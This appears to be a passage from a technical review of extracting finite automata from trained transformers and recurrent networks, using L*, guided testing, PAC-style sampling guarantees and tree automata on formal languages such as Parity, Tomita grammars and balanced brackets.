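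Finding the counterexample would still not produce a machine that is both small and accurate. Suppose the "only ones" model labels 0 followed by up to 52 ones as garbage, and 0 followed by any longer run as "only ones so far". Then any two of the prefixes 0, 01, 011, …, up to 0 followed by 53 ones, get different labels when some run of ones is appended to both. By the Myhill-Nerode criterion, a machine needs at least 54 states to reproduce this mistake. If two zeros can outweigh roughly twice as many ones, three zeros three times as many, and so on, no finite automaton can match the model exactly. Stopping early keeps the machine readable but leaves out the error.

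### How a single symbol loses its influence

Adriaensen and Maene attribute the failures to attention saturation, meaning that the symbol that matters can no longer change the output enough. They base this on a lemma about standard softmax attention from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), which proves that replacing any one symbol except the last in a string of length *n* changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by *n*.

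In the proof, the parameters are fixed, so every attention score lies between −*A* and *A* for some number *A*, whatever the length of the string. The softmax therefore gives any one position in a string of length *n* a weight of at most *e*²ᴬ/(*n* − 1). The other operations in a layer can magnify a change only by a bounded factor, and the number of layers does not grow with the string, so the effect of changing one symbol still shrinks as 1/*n*.

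The constant can be very large, so the lemma does not predict the length at which a given model fails. It also does not imply that the model must fail, since two vectors can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises "starts with 1" at every length, though its confidence falls as the strings get longer.

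They also describe a simpler one-layer model that does fail. Its attention gives the first symbol *e*ᶜ times the weight of any other position. This works like a vote in which the first symbol has *e*ᶜ votes and every other symbol has one. A 1 votes for "accept", a 0 votes for "reject", and a special classification token adds one vote for "reject". A string of *L* symbols that consists of 0 followed by ones gets *L* − 1 votes for "accept" and *e*ᶜ + 1 for "reject", so the model wrongly accepts it when *L* > *e*ᶜ + 2. If the first symbol has 129 votes, the first mistake comes at length 132, the same length at which the trained model failed.

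But this model can't explain the low score on random strings. In a random string of length 1,000, the numbers of ones and zeros typically differ by only about 32, far too few to outweigh 129. The model would therefore label nearly all such strings correctly, whereas the trained transformers scored 0.525. The transformers may also have a slight constant preference for one label, which decides the output when the first symbol's weight gets small. The rotary position encodings could also be responsible, because they make attention depend on distance and the transformers were trained only on distances up to 32.

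Chiang and Cholak showed experimentally that dilution is a real problem for this language. They trained small transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None of the settings gave perfect accuracy, and after training on length 10 the models were hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the trained models gave to the first symbol of the long test strings.

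They multiply the attention scores by log *n* before the softmax, so the first symbol's advantage becomes *n*ᶜ instead of *e*ᶜ and grows with the string's length. With this change, the transformers generalised perfectly from all four training lengths. If Adriaensen and Maene's "starts with 1" models were trained with the same change and their agreement with the extracted machine stayed high at length 1,000, dilution would be the likely cause of the original mismatch.

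The lemma applies less directly to some of the other failures. In the two-square grid, the deciding symbol is the last one. The bound does not apply to it because its vector reaches the output without passing through attention. The trained model must still have relied on attention, which allowed the many zeros to outweigh the final 1. The length languages have no deciding symbol. Their symbols are all identical, so a one-layer model can tell two lengths apart only by how much weight its four heads give to the beginning-of-sequence symbol. That weight has to encode the remainder while its upper limit shrinks as 1/*n*.

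### The reset-sequence hypothesis

A reset sequence is a string that brings an automaton to the same state whatever state it started in. Once it has occurred, the symbols before it no longer affect the state. In "only ones", the symbol 0 is a reset sequence because it always leads to the garbage state. In the two-square grid, both symbols are reset sequences. In the three-square grid, 00 and 11 are reset sequences, but 01 and 10 are not. "Starts with 1" has no reset sequences, but its first symbol alone determines the state.

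Adriaensen and Maene propose that one-layer transformers can learn solutions that generalise when a finite number of symbols determines the state. This fits the poor results for the other languages. In D1, the reset sequences 00 and 11 both lead to the garbage state, so a string that ends in one of the other two states cannot contain a reset sequence. In the length languages and Parity, each symbol permutes the states, so two different states never merge and no reset sequence exists.

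The trained models' attention patterns agree with the hypothesis, at least on 010101, the only string Adriaensen and Maene show. Two heads of the "only ones" model attend strongly to zeros, and one head of the "starts with 1" model attends almost only to the first symbol. In the two-square grid model, all four heads focus on the current symbol. The three-square model has one head for each of the current symbol and the two before it.

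This is still very little evidence, since it comes from a few languages, with three transformers for each, all with the same one-layer design. Adriaensen and Maene call it anecdotal and ask for ablations and causal interventions, which would show whether the heads do what their attention patterns suggest. "Generalise" can only mean to length 100 here, because two of the four favourable languages drop to about 0.5 at length 1,000. The three-square grid also meets the condition only partly, because no fixed number of recent symbols determines the state of an alternating string.

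The "only ones" model misclassifies the string 011…1, even though the string contains a reset sequence and a single symbol determines the state. Success therefore also seems to depend on how much of the total attention the deciding symbols receive, which varies with the string as well as the language. The language in which the third symbol from the end is 1 would be a useful test. Every string of three symbols is a reset sequence for its eight-state machine, so the original hypothesis predicts that a one-layer transformer can learn a solution that generalises.

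### States in larger transformers

More recent studies of how larger transformers represent the states of an automaton use permutation tasks. Each input symbol reorders a few objects, and the model must output the resulting order after every step, which amounts to predicting the state of an automaton without reset sequences.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to track the order of three or five objects. A linear classifier could read the current state from the later layers, which supports the idea that states occupy distinct places in the activation space. In some models, though, the six orders of three objects formed the corners of a triangular prism instead of getting six independent directions. One axis of the prism encoded parity (whether an odd or even number of swaps produces the order), and a plane at right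 angles to it divided the states into three pairs.

These models stayed accurate on parity for longer strings than on the full state, so they can lose track of the exact state while keeping part of the information about it. Accuracy was near perfect up to a cutoff close to the training length, then dropped steeply.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a more extreme version of this loss, even within the training length of 100 symbols. One of their tasks uses the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. Between positions 17 and 100, a four-layer transformer identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct state only 24.98% of the time, no better than guessing within the class. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden vectors could also recover the class but hardly ever the state, so on these longer prefixes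 the transformer has at best one direction per class.

With all 24 permutations of four objects, the model did not solve the problem even after five million training updates. It tracked the state with at least 75% accuracy only up to nine symbols. From position 17 on, it reliably predicted the state's parity but picked the correct state from the 12 with that parity only about one time in twelve.

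L* could easily miss this. With state labels, it needs 577 queries to learn the 24-state target machine, none longer than two symbols. If the transformer labels all of them correctly and the parallel walk stops early, the extraction returns the full 24-state machine even if the transformer distinguishes only two groups of states on longer strings. This is a prediction that could be tested by running the extraction on such a transformer.

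The evidence from larger models therefore only partly supports the idea that each state has its own direction. States can share components, and groups of states can become indistinguishable on longer strings. Both studies also trained their models to output the state, so they don't show whether a transformer that only accepts or rejects strings keeps separate directions for states with the same label.

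## Parity and counting: time-outs and oversized automata

If the search for counterexamples finds one of the transformer's mistakes, L* has to build an automaton that reproduces it. The extraction may then run until the time limit, or end with an automaton too large to read. This is clearest for languages that require counting modulo some number, such as Parity, the simplest of them.

### The Parity runs

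Adriaensen and Maene ran three extractions for Parity in each of these settings:

| Version | Training strings | How well the transformers did | Extracted machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | random | F1 of 0.982 at length 10, 0.591 at length 100 | target, target, time-out |
| 2025 | mixed | average correct length about 17 | target twice, one time-out |
| 2025 | accepted only | average correct length about 15 | target twice, one time-out |

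The training strings had 32 symbols, so the 2025 transformers typically made their first mistake about halfway through a string of that length. The 2024 transformers had an F1 score of only 0.802 on their training set.

Six of the nine runs nevertheless returned the two-state target. L* needs only five labels to propose it, and the parallel walk accepted the proposal before reaching a string that the transformer mislabels. The transformers trained on accepted strings labelled only 47% of the last ten positions correctly, so roughly half of long strings would have been counterexamples to the target.

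In the remaining runs, the search did find mistakes, and L* kept adding states until the time limit. Adriaensen and Maene remark that the large machine from the 2025 run on mixed data describes the transformer slightly better than the target does. The gain for the other two time-outs can be calculated from the averages, because two of the three machines in each setting score the same as the target, so any difference must come from the third. With accepted strings only, the large machine predicted the transformer's last ten labels about 14 percentage points more often than the target did, though probably on only eight test strings. In 2024, its F1 score was higher than the target's by about 0.06 at length 100 and by 0.29 at length 1,000. This growth with length suggests that the transformer's output on long strings settles into a simple pattern, such as repeating one label, which a larger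 automaton can reproduce.

### Time-outs with a nearly perfect transformer

The transformers for Parity had clearly not learned their language, but extraction can also time out on a model that looks almost perfect. In 2024, the transformers for D2 had F1 scores that rounded to 1.000 on random strings of length 10, 100 and 1,000, but two of the three state-prediction runs timed out. The third returned the four-state target.

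As in the 2025 tests, the garbage state hides most mistakes. The chance that a uniformly random string is still outside this state halves every two symbols. After 31 symbols it is 1 in 65,536, so a training set of 10,000 random strings probably contains none that stay valid that long. But many of the prefixes in L*'s table avoid the garbage state, and one wrong label among them is enough to make L* add states.

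By contrast, the three D2 extractions after mixed training in 2025 ended quickly, even though those transformers often made mistakes. Whether an extraction times out therefore depends less on how many mistakes the transformer makes than on whether the search finds one.

### Thirty states for a three-state language

Zhang and colleagues also obtained large automata from BERT, with about 30 states each for Tomita 3 and divisibility by 3. The minimal automata have five and three states, respectively.

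On a data set with about as many accepted as rejected strings, BERT labelled 92.2% correctly for Tomita 3 and 47.8% for divisibility by 3, which is no better than chance. The automaton extracted for divisibility by 3 is therefore a poor description of a network that had not learned the language.

The Tomita 3 automaton agrees with BERT on 97.3% of the strings, while the five-state target agrees on 92.2%, which is BERT's accuracy. The roughly 25 extra states therefore add five percentage points of agreement, so at least some of them must describe actual mistakes by BERT. These mistakes may come from longer runs. Tomita 3 requires telling odd-length runs of ones from even-length ones, and if BERT can do this only for short runs, an automaton that copies it needs separate states for longer runs.

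BERT scored between 47% and 54% on five languages: Parity, Tomita 5, Tomita 6, and divisibility by 3 and by 5. In all of them, every symbol permutes the states (for the divisibility languages, the remainders), so later symbols never erase the effect of earlier ones. Divisibility by 2 and by 4 depends only on the last one or two digits, and BERT got every string right. It also got every string right for the language of even-length strings over a single symbol, even though that language's automaton does permute its states. Membership there depends only on length, which BERT can read off its position encoding as long as it has seen that length before.

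On Parity, the extracted automaton matched BERT on 99.6% of strings, while the stand-in matched it on only 49.9%. L* can't have found the correct two-state machine from a few short strings, because BERT's accuracy was 50.1%, so that machine would agree with BERT on only 50.1% of strings. More likely, BERT gave nearly every string the same label and L* returned an automaton that does the same, though this doesn't explain why the stand-in failed.

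### When a large automaton is the right answer

L* learns the language that the network accepts, and the minimal automaton of that language can be much larger than the target. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model computes Parity correctly for strings of up to *k* symbols and rejects everything longer. To copy it, an automaton must track both the parity and the length:

- The empty string needs one state.
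- Each length from 1 to *k* − 1 needs two, one for odd and one for even.
- Strings of length *k* with an odd number of ones need one accepting state.
- All other strings share a garbage state. These are the strings longer than *k*, and those of length *k* with an even number of ones, which no continuation can make acceptable.

No two of these states can merge, because the shorter of two prefixes always has a longer accepted continuation, and states reached by prefixes of equal length differ in parity. The total number of states is 1 + 2(*k* − 1) + 1 + 1 = 2*k* + 1. For *k* = 17, the minimal automaton has 35 states, and a two-state automaton would be wrong on half of all strings of length 18.

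This model's errors follow a very regular pattern. Suppose instead that it labelled the 262,144 strings of length 18 without any pattern. There are at most *s*²ˢ · 2ˢ automata with *s* states over two symbols, since each state has two transitions and one label. For *s* = 9,000 that is about 2 to the power of 245,000, but the strings can be labelled in 2 to the power of 262,144 ways. So practically every such labelling needs more than 9,000 states.

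No finite automaton can count without a modulus if the count is unbounded. A model that accepts strings with more ones than zeros has to track the surplus, which can be any whole number. An automaton that is correct on all strings of up to *m* symbols needs about *m* states, so L* can keep finding counterexamples and adding states forever.

Larger automata take longer to extract. For an efficient version of L* that learns Moore machines, *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a bound on the order of ℓ*n*² + *n* log *m* output queries, where ℓ is the number of symbols, *n* the number of states and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 2,600 queries for the 35-state machine and more than 160 million for a 9,000-state machine. The original algorithm could need up to 68,000 table cells for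 the 35-state machine. A 30-second limit might cut off even that extraction, so a time-out does not prove that the transformer's mistakes are irregular.

### Where the extra states come from

Zhang and colleagues take the 30 states as evidence of memorisation. They think attention can't process a string symbol by symbol once the language involves counting, so the transformer stores common long patterns instead of learning the simple rule behind them.

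If this means that the automaton records individual training strings, the automaton is too small to do so. By the same count as above, a 30-state automaton takes about 324 bits to specify, but the labels of a thousand unrelated strings, roughly the size of the data set, take a thousand bits. BERT may still have memorised its training strings, but the automaton would not be a record of them. Comparing BERT's accuracy on training strings with its accuracy on fresh strings of the same lengths would test for memorisation more directly, but Zhang and colleagues report only one accuracy per language.

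Adriaensen and Maene instead attribute the extra states to the learner. Exact algorithms such as L* do not tolerate noise, so a mistake on a handful of strings can force new states just as a real distinction would. This account fits the experiments of Weiss and colleagues on badly trained recurrent networks, where a longer time limit made the extracted automata seven times larger but only slightly more accurate. The account does not explain why the transformer makes the mistakes, so memorisation could still be the cause.

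The stand-in may have added errors of its own in Zhang and colleagues' extractions. It disagreed with BERT on 10% of the strings for Tomita 3 and on 35% for divisibility by 3. But it can't be the general cause of oversized automata, because Adriaensen and Maene used no stand-in and still got them. For Tomita 3, the automaton is also closer to BERT than the stand-in is, which suggests that its extra states don't mainly copy the stand-in's errors.

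To separate these explanations, one could train BERT on divisibility by 3 twice, using different samples of strings from the same source, and extract two automata from each model, one with BERT answering the membership queries and one with the stand-in. If the automaton is much smaller when BERT answers, the stand-in caused the extra states. If it stays large and the two samples lead to different automata, each more accurate on its own training strings, BERT has memorised. If both samples lead to the same large automaton, the mistakes are systematic, as in the 35-state example. As a control for the learner's contribution, one could run L* on the correct three-state automaton with the labels of a small fixed set of strings flipped, and count the states it returns.

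### What attention can express

A transformer might fail at Parity because no setting of its weights computes it, or because training does not find the right setting. The first is true for unique hard attention, a simplified kind of attention in which each position copies only the vector with the highest score. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) reviews results showing that if positions can only look backwards and have no position encoding, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which do not include Parity. Adding position encodings lets them recognise some other languages, but not Parity.

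Trained transformers use softmax attention, which averages over all positions and can therefore count. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer softmax transformer for Parity by hand, but its position encoding depends on the length of the whole string, which is not available in advance when a model reads from left to right. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this dependence and several other impractical assumptions, using four layers instead of two. Its construction uses attention to find the position whose number equals the count of ones, then checks whether that position is odd or even.

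They also proved that one layer is not enough. In a one-layer transformer, each symbol adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and the denominator of every attention average. The label therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, whose degree does not grow with the length of the string. A known theorem limits how often flipping one bit can change such a sign, so the model's average sensitivity grows hardly faster than √*n*, whereas Parity requires *n*. Majority, which one layer can compute, comes close to the limit, with an average sensitivity of about 8 on strings of 101 symbols.

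Adriaensen and Maene's transformers all have one layer, but they also have layer normalisation, which the proof leaves out, and rotary position encodings. The argument still seems to apply, at least if the feed-forward network is piecewise linear, because rotary encodings only change the fixed amounts and normalisation adds only divisions and square roots, which the proof's logic can express. If so, the two-state machine cannot correctly describe any of these transformers. The runs that ended quickly with the target must then have returned an automaton that is wrong on some longer strings, and it was correct for the runs that timed out not to accept it.

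The theorem does not explain why the mistakes began around 17 symbols, because it only concerns what happens as strings get longer. It also does not cover BERT, which has many layers.

### What training finds

Lin and Barcelo say that transformers are extremely difficult to train on Parity and, in line with Hahn and Rofin's result, attribute this to Parity's sensitivity. More recently, researchers have tried to determine exactly which regular languages a transformer can learn from short strings and then recognise on long ones.

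The main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language that can count how many earlier positions satisfy a condition, compare such counts, and use the results in further conditions. Earlier studies had found that transformers tend to generalise to longer strings on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on others. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) determines which regular languages have a C-RASP program. They are the languages that can be built from depth-bounded Dyck languages by chaining automata, so that each reads the states of the one before. This excludes any language whose automaton contains a non-trivial permutation of states, including Parity, all the languages over 0 and 1 that BERT failed to learn, and Tomita 3. The paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether a given automaton's language has a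 C-RASP program.

C-RASP also excludes the flip-flop, a memory that keeps the latest of two signals and ignores irrelevant symbols. Yang and colleagues compare two very similar languages on which transformers generalised very differently: strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings made of the blocks ab and aabb. The second language contains a flip-flop. The prefixes a and aab both have one more a than b, but only the first may continue with another a, so they belong to different states. From either state, reading ba leads to the state of a, and reading baab leads to the state of aab. The current state therefore depends on which of these two signals came last, and overall counts are not enough to determine this because each signal contains as many a's as b's.

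To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to predict states on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for languages in C-RASP but fell sharply soon beyond the training length for the others. For each language, they tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five models fitted the training lengths perfectly. Their main plot shows the best of these, so the results show what training can find rather than what a single run is likely to find.

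These findings conflict with Adriaensen and Maene's reset-sequence hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, reset sequences make the grid languages learnable, but they also make those languages flip-flops and put them outside the class. The basic building blocks of the class are D1 and D2, on which their transformers performed poorly.

Differences in set-up may explain much of this. In the two-square grid, the last symbol decides the state, and a transformer can read that symbol directly. Yang and colleagues blocked this shortcut by putting a separator after each symbol and asking for the state at the separator. For D1, their decomposition uses three nested levels of counting, which may be too many for one layer. Their own models had up to four layers, and sometimes as many as twelve. The three-square grid fits the newer theory, since transformers trained on it did not generalise to length 1,000.

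More recent experiments confirm the difference between counting and Parity. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested families of counting, majority and parity tasks, each in six sizes. On longer strings, accuracy was at least 96.8% on the majority tasks and also close to perfect on the counting tasks, but the transformers did not generalise on the parity tasks.

As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the theoretical guarantees assume an idealised learning procedure and apply to transformers with absolute position encodings or none, so they do not cover the rotary encodings in Adriaensen and Maene's models. They also don't specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs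 in general, or for transformers with two or more layers. For a restricted fragment, a sufficient length can be computed, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

The proof links training length to equivalence queries. If the training length were computable, an algorithm could decide whether two programs accept the same language, which is impossible for C-RASP in general. An extraction procedure therefore has no general theoretical guarantee of a string length beyond which it can safely stop looking for counterexamples.

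## Extraction from the transformer's answers alone

L* itself doesn't use the network's activations. Only the search for counterexamples does, and a simple test can replace it. The test labels a batch of strings with both the network and the proposed automaton, and accepts the automaton if all the labels match. The program then needs only the network's answers, so it treats a transformer exactly like a recurrent network. The quality of the result depends on which strings are in the batch.

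### A competition with two transformers

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition asked participants to replace trained networks with simpler models that behave the same way. Of its 21 networks, 11 accept or reject strings and 10 are language models (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). Each group contained one transformer, and the other 19 networks were recurrent. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted anything.

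According to TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), participants received the complete networks and the validation strings, about a tenth of the data, but not the training strings. The organisers ran each submission on hidden test strings and computed a score, where lower is better:

score = ½ · error rate + ¼ · (memory used / network's memory) + ¼ · (CPU time / network's CPU time)

For the networks that accept or reject, the error rate is the share of test strings that the submission and the network label differently, so a submission has to copy the network's mistakes too.

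The transformer in this group has one layer, six attention heads and 12-dimensional vectors. It had learned a regular language over 64 symbols, with a reported test accuracy of 1.0. The three best teams all had an error rate of zero on it. Error rates for tasks of this type are all multiples of 0.00001, so there were probably 100,000 test strings. If so, a perfect score means with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate on similar strings is below about 0.003%.

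The error rates were tied, so the ranking depended on memory use. The three submissions used 92, 96 and 120 mebibytes, mostly overhead from the software that ran them. The team that won the overall competition came third on this transformer.

Two of the three teams published the size of their automaton, and both had two states. The "SL.4" in the benchmark's name for the language means strictly 4-local, so whether a string belongs depends only on which blocks of four neighbouring symbols it contains. Detecting a single forbidden block of four symbols takes five states, so if the language really requires blocks of four, the two-state automaton is not the target machine. Yet it matched the transformer on every test string, and the transformer was right on nearly all of them. Two states are therefore enough to label this test set, and the test can't show whether the transformer learned anything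 about longer blocks.

The second-placed team's query count also supports this. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, report 129 membership queries and one equivalence query for this transformer. L* needs 129 labels to cover ε, the 64 single symbols and the 64 two-symbol strings that start with one particular symbol. So L* built the automaton from strings of at most two symbols, and the equivalence query then tested it on random strings of 22 symbols.

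Automata with near-perfect scores can still differ greatly in structure, as happened with a recurrent network in the same competition, an LSTM that had also learned a language over 64 symbols. Mayr and colleagues submitted an automaton with two states for it, and the winning team submitted one with 18. On 100,000 strings, the two-state automaton would have made one error and the 18-state automaton two.

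The organisers' own baseline did use the networks' internal values, by clustering the hidden vectors of the recurrent networks and treating each cluster as a state. Its error rate was between 45% and 52% on the six recurrent networks trained on regular languages, but this comparison is unfair to the baseline because the organisers had removed the networks on which it worked perfectly.

### Test strings that start from known states

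The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, used a method that Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, had developed earlier. They choose the test strings with the help of the current proposal. A typical test string has three parts:

1. a prefix that takes the proposal to one of its states,
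2. a random stretch of symbols,
3. a suffix that distinguishes some of the proposal's states from each other.

The prefix lets the search start from states that random strings rarely reach. In a language of brackets and 26 letters, a uniformly drawn string begins with five opening brackets about once in 17 million draws. If the proposal has a state for depth five, the program starts there. The suffix helps when the random stretch has led the network and the proposal to states that differ but have the same label, because the difference may not affect the label until a few symbols later. In the competition, the team also tested the validation strings.

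Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, compares this search with uniform sampling and with the partition method of Weiss and colleagues. He trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars until they labelled all training and test strings correctly, and limited each extraction to 500 seconds. The table lists the number of states in some of the resulting automata.

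| Language | Target machine | Partition | Uniform sampling | Tests from known states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Muškardin uses the automaton's size as a measure of accuracy. L* never proposes an automaton with more states than the minimal one for the network's language, so a larger automaton means the search has found more of the distinctions the network makes. But size does not measure how often the automaton predicts the network's label. For the badly trained networks of Weiss and colleagues, much larger automata were only slightly more accurate.

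A separate run on Tomita 3 shows where the extra states come from. Both searches soon found the correct five-state machine. Uniform sampling then needed 33,929 strings to find a mistake by the network, while the guided search, which starts its tests from known states, needed 1,428. After that, the guided search never needed more than 124 tests to find the next counterexample, while uniform sampling needed over 20,000 each time. Once the proposal has states for the region where the network makes mistakes, new tests can start inside that region.

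The result for brackets differs from what Weiss and colleagues reported. Muškardin's network had learned balanced brackets nested up to five deep, and both the partition search and uniform sampling stopped after two counterexamples. Guided tests found further counterexamples to both resulting automata. Starting from the automaton found by uniform sampling, they took 166 strings on average per counterexample. A variant that more often picks symbols that change the proposed automaton's state took at most 14, because it spends little time on letters, which don't affect the depth. All these comparisons used recurrent networks, so the only evidence on guided testing for transformers comes from the competition.

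### When learning has to stop early

Several of the competition's networks had not learned a regular language, so there was no correct automaton and the learner could continue forever. The automaton a team submitted then depended on when the team stopped the learner. Muškardin and colleagues chose between L* and a learner that Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani described in 1994. If the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists, both learners end with the same minimal automaton.

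The Kearns-Vazirani learner stores its labels in a decision tree instead of a table. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each leaf stands for a state. To find the state of a prefix, the learner starts at the root, queries the network on the prefix followed by the node's suffix, and follows the branch for the answer, repeating this until it reaches a leaf. Each counterexample splits one leaf in two, which adds one state. If the target language is "strings that start with 1", the first proposal has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample 1 leads to the two-state machine for "contains a 1", and the counterexample 01 then leads to the three-state target.

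L* needs fewer rounds than the Kearns-Vazirani learner and depends less on good tests, because filling its table can reveal new states without a counterexample. But one round can add many states. In the Tomita 3 run, the guided search's proposal grew from 39 to 257 states after a single counterexample. With the Kearns-Vazirani learner, a limit of 200 rounds gives an automaton with about 200 states, so the experimenter can choose how large the approximation gets.

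Mayr and colleagues kept L* but changed what it returns at the time limit. Weiss and colleagues' program returns its latest proposed automaton, which ignores all labels collected after that proposal. Mayr and colleagues instead build a *partial model*, a new automaton read off the unfinished table. They stopped the learner every three hours, saved a partial model, and continued with the same table. In an unfinished table, some transitions may have a destination that matches no state, and they don't explain how they fill these gaps.

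Partial models are most useful when a single revision takes too long. For an LSTM that had learned to tell enzymes from other proteins, L* had not reached its first equivalence query after 21 hours and 4.8 million membership queries, so there was no earlier proposal to return. The partial model still predicted the network's label for about 98% of the test strings.

The table compares the two ways of stopping on the three networks that the winners found not to be regular. Each cell gives the error rate and, where there is one, the number of states.

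| Network | Same answer for every string | Kearns-Vazirani, stopped early | Partial model from L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, context-free language | 7.3% | 0.7%, about 200 | 3.1%, 33,700 |
| GRU, context-free language | 6.8% | 1.5%, about 1,500 | 5.2%, 18,300 |
| LSTM, enzymes | 29.0% | 0.8%, about 500 | 2.2%, 16,000 |

(The first column is an inference from pairs of other submissions whose error rates are either identical or add up to exactly 100%. The winners' report prints its error rates with a percent sign, but the organisers' table shows that they are fractions.)

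The automata from the Kearns-Vazirani learner are far smaller and also more accurate. The learner may not be the only reason, since the two teams also tested on different strings. The result still makes sense, because L* made at most three equivalence queries on each of these networks, so most of its states came from working through the table systematically. Each state of the Kearns-Vazirani automaton came from a string on which the previous proposal had failed, and the validation strings in the winners' tests came from the same source as the hidden test strings.

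Extraction can also fail to find a good automaton when one exists. This happened with a recurrent network and could happen with a transformer too. The network had learned a regular language and labelled 99.8% of its test strings correctly, so the target machine for that language would have had an error rate of about 0.2% as a model of the network. The winners' automaton had 7,708 states and an error rate of 7.5%, and the partial model had 38,400 states and an error rate of 8.4%. The network probably mislabelled many of the learners' queries, which may look quite unlike its training strings, and neither learner could return the target machine after recording those labels.

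### What random sampling guarantees

Uniform sampling finds fewer counterexamples than guided testing, but it provides a statistical guarantee. Mayr and Yovine (2018) proposed learning approximately correct automata with this kind of guarantee in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*. In a work-in-progress paper, *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) apply the idea to transformers.

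The experimenter fixes a distribution over test inputs, an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. At the *i*-th equivalence query, the program draws

*n*ᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

inputs independently, and accepts the proposal if the network agrees with it on all of them.

The formula comes from bounding the probability that the program accepts a bad proposal. Suppose the proposal is wrong on more than a share ε of the distribution. One draw misses all the errors with probability less than 1 − ε, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). For *n* = *n*ᵢ, this last bound equals δ/2ⁱ. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … over all equivalence queries is at most δ, so the probability that the program ever accepts a proposal with an error rate above ε is also at most δ, however many queries it makes.

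For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the program draws 369 inputs at the first query and about 69 more at each later one, reaching 993 at the tenth. Halving the allowed error ε doubles the sample, but requiring more confidence adds relatively few inputs because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Mayr and colleagues used ε = δ = 0.01 in the competition, for which the formula gives 530 strings for their one equivalence query on the transformer.

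The guarantee covers only errors under the chosen distribution. If all test strings have 22 symbols, it does not apply to strings of 23. It also permits automata that fail to capture the rule that defines a language. D1 has only one accepted string of length 22, so an automaton that rejects everything is wrong on one string in about four million and satisfies the guarantee for any practical ε.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare failures for the same reason. Adriaensen and Maene's best transformer for "only ones" first mislabels a 0 followed by ones when the string is 54 symbols long. A uniformly random binary string of that length has a 2⁻⁵⁴ chance of being this one, so a program that tested a million strings per second would need more than 500 years on average to draw it. Muškardin warns that such guarantees can create a "false sense of security" when the sampling distribution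 does not match how people use the network.

### Brackets as trees

A DFA cannot recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth, so da Silva and Yovine turn strings into trees. An opening bracket becomes a node with two children. The left child holds whatever is inside the pair, and the right child is the matching closing bracket, with the rest of the string below it.

A tree automaton works from the leaves upwards and computes the state of each node from the node's symbol and the states of its children. Balanced brackets need only two states, W for a balanced string and C for a closing bracket followed by a balanced string:

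- An empty leaf gets W.
- A closing bracket above W gets C.
- An opening bracket with W on the left and C on the right gets W.

The automaton accepts a tree when its root gets W. L* also works on trees: the rows of its table are trees, and the columns are larger trees with a gap where the row's tree fits. An earlier method learned such automata from recurrent networks, but it searched the network's internal states for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine instead look for counterexamples among uniformly sampled trees.

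They also found that the original learner never tests whether the network can recognise unbalanced strings. Many trees over these symbols do not encode a balanced string, and the learner labels all of them "reject" without querying the network. It would therefore extract exactly the grammar of balanced brackets even from a network that accepted every string of brackets.

Their second learner asks the network about trees whose strings are unbalanced. They ran both learners on a transformer that another researcher had trained to classify bracket strings, and in which every position can attend to the whole string:

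| | Unbalanced strings rejected unasked | Transformer asked about unbalanced strings |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 53 |
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Trees with unbalanced strings | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the transformer | 33 | 9,535 |

(For the first learner, a separate program recorded the transformer's answers for these 78 trees without passing them on.)

The transformer accepts strings with surplus closing brackets and strings with surplus opening brackets in roughly equal numbers. On the balanced strings that da Silva and Yovine sampled, the two extracted grammars agree and describe balanced brackets correctly. So the two-state automaton fits the transformer on balanced strings but does not show that the transformer often accepts unbalanced ones.

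The 79% acceptance rate in the right-hand column does not estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general, because the learner chose most of these trees while exploring. The rate may also count some strings more than once, since different trees can encode the same string.

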